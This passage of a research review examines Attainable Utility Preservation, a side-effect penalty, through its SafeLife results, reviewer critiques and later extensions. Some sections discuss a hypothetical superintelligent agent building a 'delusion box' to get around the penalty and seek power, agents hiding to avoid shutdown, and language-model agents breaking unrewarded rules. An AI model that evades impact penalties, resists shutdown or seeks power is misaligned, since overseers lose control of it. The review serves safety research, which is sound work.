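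One of the paper's experiments counts against this. At a reviewer's suggestion, Turner et al. used the primary reward as the auxiliary reward. The resulting agent earned about as much reward as PPO and caused about as many side effects. They attributed this to a lack of correlation between side effects and changes in attainable utility for the primary reward. This makes sense because an agent rewarded for filling blue squares can usually do so just as well after the green patterns are gone, and perhaps more easily if they were in the way.

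The experiment shows that a single auxiliary reward can completely fail to reflect damage to patterns, even when it is a sensible goal that the agent can learn. This does not refute the claim that most goals become harder to achieve when patterns are destroyed, because the primary reward is only one goal and does not depend on green cells.

AUP_proj also tests whether nearly any goal is enough, because its random weighted sum of pixels is closer to an arbitrary goal than a trained encoder's output is. If nearly any goal were enough, AUP_proj should have done about as well as AUP. It came close on append-still and did well on append-spawn, if the more favorable account is right, but it did no better than PPO on prune-still-easy and no better than DQN on append-still-easy. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli say it slightly reduced side effects on the three tasks without spawners. Some of this weakness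 may come from its λ, which was apparently much smaller than AUP's.

A narrower explanation fits these results at least as well. Green patterns are part of what varies from screen to screen, so the encoder's output may change when they are damaged in a way that other rewards don't. One could check this by measuring how much the auxiliary Q-values change when an agent destroys a green pattern, compared with when it moves a crate or fills a blue square. Turner and colleagues say that a better understanding of these Q-functions would help explain their results.

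The other explanation is that AUP may learn faster. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that its penalty might accidentally act as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards good behavior and so helps it learn a task faster. Designers normally need to know the task to write a shaping reward. On append-still-easy, AUP needed only about 1.4 million steps of practice at the task to reach the level PPO reached in 2 million. By then λ had risen to only about 0.04, so a fairly weak penalty would have to account for the faster learning.

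Only some of the tasks provide evidence of shaping. AUP earned more reward than PPO on append-spawn and append-still-easy, though its lead on append-still-easy disappeared in the sweep. It earned less than PPO on append-still. If shaping does occur, it may depend little on attainable utility. In the submitted version, Turner and colleagues reported that Naive also learned append-still-easy faster than PPO. An agent loses points when cells it has placed on blue squares die, so any penalty that discourages it from disturbing the board might help it keep those cells alive.

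Neither explanation accounts for why the agent did worse with more auxiliary rewards. With four, it caused more side effects than with one and earned less than a third as much reward, and with eight it earned almost nothing. If attainable utilities for different goals rise and fall together, adding goals should change little. If they don't, adding goals should help the penalty cover more kinds of damage. That happened in the gridworlds, where extra rewards reduced side effects without hurting the task. The penalty is an average, so extra rewards don't automatically make it larger. Turner and colleagues say the results with four and eight rewards surprised them.

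The sweep may not have tested different goals. With a one-number code, the auxiliary reward is the encoder's output, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli mention only one encoder when describing the sweep. Unless they trained others, all eight auxiliary rewards were identical, each with a separately trained Q-function. This would explain why the extra rewards didn't help, but not why the agent stopped earning reward.

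Turner and colleagues also wondered why AUP needed only one auxiliary reward in SafeLife but about five in the much smaller box puzzle, and why it did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks easier. The training schedule may partly explain the difference between the two tasks. Every agent trains on append-still-easy, the task on which AUP did best, before starting append-spawn. Agents on prune-still-easy get no such practice, and they use settings chosen for a task in which the agent builds patterns rather than removes them.

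## What are the method's limits, and how have others responded?

The five NeurIPS reviewers of Turner and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much it added. One called it ground-breaking because very little work on side effects existed and this was the first to get strong results outside toy problems. But the same reviewer considered it only a proof of concept, not a thorough test of AUP against its competitors. Two others thought the paper simply applied an existing technique to an existing environment, one of them adding that it did so "with little to no modification".

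Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replied that their contribution was showing that AUP could scale. The gridworlds had given little reason to prefer AUP to relative reachability, so the case for AUP depended on results in larger worlds. They also knew of a team trying to train agents to preserve reachability in SafeLife, which had found even append-still-easy far too hard. The reviewers were right that the method had barely changed, and Turner later wrote that scaling it up took less engineering than he had expected. If anything, this makes the result more useful, since some researchers had thought AUP would become impractical in a large world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the paper for a newsletter, also considered scaling its main result, and added that AUP sped up learning "for some reason".

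The reviewers asked for comparisons that the final paper lacks. One wanted a comparison with constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping specified quantities under a limit. Turner and colleagues considered this a different problem, because listing every constraint is as hard as listing every penalty. But an agent with an explicit constraint on green cells would have shown how close AUP came to the safety achievable in these levels.

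Another reviewer asked what a given percentage reduction in side effects would mean in a more realistic environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli replied that realistic environments may contain too many ways to cause damage for a supervised penalty to cover, which favors a penalty learned without supervision. Their reply explains why a method like AUP would be useful in such environments, but doesn't show that AUP would work there.

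### When doing nothing is not safe

AUP treats the no-op as harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this fails for tasks that need continuous control. If an agent driving a car on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash.

The SafeLife version of AUP reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its Q-value for doing nothing is based on a single idle step followed by good actions, and one idle step on an empty road changes little. The problem remains when the car has to swerve immediately. Suppose the auxiliary Q-value is 12 after a swerve and 0 after a crash. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.2 for swerving and 0 for doing nothing and crashing. The agent will swerve only if doing so earns at least 1.2 more task reward.

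Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no no-op action. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's actions with those of a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing such a policy takes time and is not always possible.

Comparing each action with the no-op at the same step removes the agent's reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes its reason to undo or prevent damage from its own earlier actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. If the penalty is calculated by simulating what would happen if the agent then stayed idle, the agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not reduce it. Krakovna and others later proposed rewarding the agent for keeping possible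 future tasks achievable, compared with a world in which it had been idle from the start. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but can also bring back its incentive to undo its own work.

Chaotic worlds pose a different problem, because a tiny disturbance can later lead to a completely different state. Lindner and colleagues argue that even ordinary actions such as moving will look high-impact, so the agent may stop acting altogether. If the designer lowers λ until it acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage. For example, an agent that walks about may change the weather slightly, which hardly matters, or it may set off a hurricane. They expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

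The SafeLife results are a partial answer, since its boards are also chaotic and AUP agents still did well on them, even with spawners. AUP doesn't penalize an action that leads to a very different board if the agent can pursue the auxiliary goal equally well there. However, the agents may have done well partly because the auxiliary Q-function is a rough estimate that probably misses most of the chaotic consequences. With a more accurate Q-function, AUP could penalize far more of the agent's actions.

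The same uncertainty affects the choice of λ. Designers often start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the behavior looks right. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the useful range is narrow, one step down can skip over it and turn an idle agent into a dangerous one. The range in SafeLife was wide enough for a value tuned on one task to work reasonably well on the other three, but nobody knows how wide it would be in other environments.

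### Exploration and partial information

AUP agents have to explore before the penalty exists. In SafeLife, the two phases that prepare the penalty make up 22% of training, and nothing in them discourages damage. In a real factory, an agent could wreck the equipment before it had learned what to preserve.

Schimpf and Fluri, who took part in the AI Safety Camp research program, argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that what an agent learns by exploring in a simulation may not hold in the real world, while nothing prevents it from causing damage if it explores in the real world instead. They therefore want methods that work from an agent's first contact with the world. They offer arguments rather than experiments, but the training schedule supports them on this point.

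Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli concede that an AUP agent can make serious mistakes during training. They expect AUP to be compatible with methods designed to prevent such mistakes, and they suggest using it for robots that can train in simulation. This doesn't answer Schimpf and Fluri's worry about simulations. Even when SafeLife agents got a new level every episode, the levels came from the same generator used for the auxiliary training.

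Reusing what an earlier agent learned could reduce the exploration. Miret and colleagues did something like this in SafeLife by training a separate safety agent to generalize across tasks and settings. But their safety agent learned from SafeLife's own side effect signal, which a designer would not have for unforeseen side effects.

Schimpf and Fluri also object that AUP assumes the agent can see the complete state of its world (full observability), which almost no real system allows. They concede that this may not matter much, because AUP should work wherever an agent can learn a value function, which doesn't require seeing everything. Turner and colleagues had not tested AUP with partial information. They also warned that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its auxiliary Q-values.

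Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the penalty to agents that are unsure what state they are in. His aim is a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it and shut it down. In the one-round version, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|U_i(b')-U_i(b)\big|$$

Here *b* is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, given as a probability for each possible state, and *b*′ is its belief about the state that follows. Each of the *k* auxiliary utilities gives a state a value between 0 and 1, and *U*_i(*b*) is the expected value of the *i*th utility under belief *b*. Suppose the only utility is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's confidence that the switch works from 90% to 60%, the penalty is 0.3.

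Nayebi also does not require a real no-op action, because inaction is only a hypothetical reference point in which the world stays exactly as it is. This works in a single round, but over many steps in a changing world, comparing against a frozen reference would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause, much as the Naive agents in SafeLife lost points for cells that the spawners created. The theory shows that AUP can be defined without full observability, but not how well a trained agent would perform.

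### Changes people would want

AUP discourages beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that yields a little toxic waste over one that yields plenty of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. Schimpf and Fluri go further and argue that an aligned AI might need to act drastically to stop a dangerous one.

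A designer can get an agent to make a particular large change by rewarding that change enough to outweigh the penalty. Schimpf and Fluri reply that nobody can list every good change in advance, which is the same frame problem that arises in listing bad ones. Missing an unforeseen benefit is less serious than causing an unforeseen disaster, though, because it leaves things as they were, while a disaster may do permanent harm. Risking missed benefits to avoid disasters seems a good tradeoff for a factory robot, but a worse one for an agent whose job is to prevent disasters, because AUP never penalizes it for doing nothing.

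Another option is to penalize only changes for the worse. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does this by imagining an action's consequences and comparing their value with that of doing nothing. This would leave many useful actions unpenalized. In AUP, however, the penalty on gains is what discourages an agent from hiding to avoid shutdown, so removing it would remove that protection.

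### Very capable agents

A separate dispute, mainly in the comments on a series of posts by Turner, concerned agents much more capable than any in SafeLife. Turner conjectured that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power, and he feared that a sufficiently intelligent agent could get around a penalty based on random auxiliary rewards. It could build a "delusion box", a device that keeps its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal constant. Every action would then look the same as the no-op, and the agent could gain power without penalty.

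Turner therefore proposed using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary reward and penalizing only gains in the agent's ability to earn it, so the agent would have to pursue its goal without becoming more able to achieve it.

Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, objected that this set the task reward directly against the penalty. She expected the agent to either do nothing or simply maximize its reward, depending on λ. She also thought this version could not prevent side effects even in principle. In her example, an AI in a laboratory is rewarded for each new virus it designs. It is penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at the job, but not for accidentally releasing a virus that kills most people, because that does not.

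Krakovna expected the proposal to do poorly in SafeLife, and Turner agreed. He explained that people can affect a SafeLife level only through the agent, so the agent protects their options by preserving its own, and there is nobody for it to gain power over. Side effects stayed at about PPO's level in the experiment that used the primary reward as the auxiliary reward, which fits their expectation. The experiment was not an exact test of Turner's proposal, because the standard AUP penalty covers losses as well as gains.

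Turner and Krakovna continued to disagree about superintelligent agents. Turner thought such an agent would avoid breaking vases while people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. He therefore thought power-seeking was the problem to solve first. Krakovna doubted that catastrophes depend on power-seeking, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world. As far as she could tell, Turner had tested his proposal only on the shutdown gridworld. She suggested a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The proposal would need to produce the first behavior, rather than only switch between the other two as λ changed.

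Shah objected that he did not know what it meant to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that caused fewer defects. He thought a strict reading would allow only actions with an immediate payoff, which would make the agent too short-sighted to be useful. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them.

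Shah also asked why limiting an agent's ability to pursue its own goal should preserve people's ability to pursue theirs. Balogh (2026) raises a related point in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, which takes up Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. Balogh notes that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options", and instead bases a measure on what happens to the person affected.

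In Balogh's small artificial world, people ask for water, and failing to serve a request within two steps counts as harm. An AUP agent that let the deadline pass by doing nothing would incur no penalty. The missing penalty is a problem wherever people depend on the agent to act, but it hardly matters in SafeLife, because an idle agent there damages no green patterns.

Balogh also shows how a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. If helping someone earns 3 points and harming them loses 100, the agent prefers harm once its own task is worth more than 103. The same applies to AUP, because its penalty is finite at any given λ. Balogh's agent instead has a veto that excludes harmful actions whenever a safe one exists, and Nayebi ranks low impact strictly above the task. But the veto depends on a definition of harm supplied in advance, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

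### From gridworlds to language models

By the time Turner announced the spotlight talk in December 2020, he was somewhat pessimistic about applying impact measures directly to artificial general intelligence. He still hoped AUP would prevent side effects in ordinary applications if it continued to scale with little overhead.

Turner later added a note to the announcement, saying that it wrongly treated reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He had come to think of reward as a signal that sets how strongly training reinforces a behavior, and not necessarily as something the trained agent wants. This correction doesn't affect the SafeLife results, which are measurements of what agents did. It does weaken the arguments about superintelligence, which assume an agent that deliberately maximizes its reward and looks for ways around the penalty.

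In October 2024, Turner wrote that he had expected AI to take a longer route through robotics and reinforcement learning, and that language models made his old examples seem "quaint". He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on such a model would understand a request to clean a room and still break vases to finish faster. It might break them by accident, though, if it misjudged the effects of its actions.

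A model that understands an instruction may still not act on everything it implies, particularly after further training on outcomes alone. In *RLVP* (2026), language model agents trained this way learned system administration and customer service tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke unrewarded rules, such as checking a precondition before acting or reading data before changing it. Adding a penalty for violations brought the rate close to zero, while task success stayed high and the agents took about as many actions as before. The old problem can therefore return when a language model trains on a narrow reward. But the designers had named the rules this penalty covered, so the experiment doesn't show that AUP would have penalized the same violations.

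According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language model agents has mostly approached the problem differently, by testing for risky behavior after training. In one such test, a second language model imitates the agent's tools, so dangerous actions can be detected without causing damage. Other systems leave the agent unchanged and block tool calls that would be hard to reverse.

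Turner thought AUP might still help here by teaching agents to check with people before taking a high-impact action, but that simply asking the agents to check might be enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since adapted the penalty to overseeing language model agents, using scores from a group of overseers in place of auxiliary Q-values.
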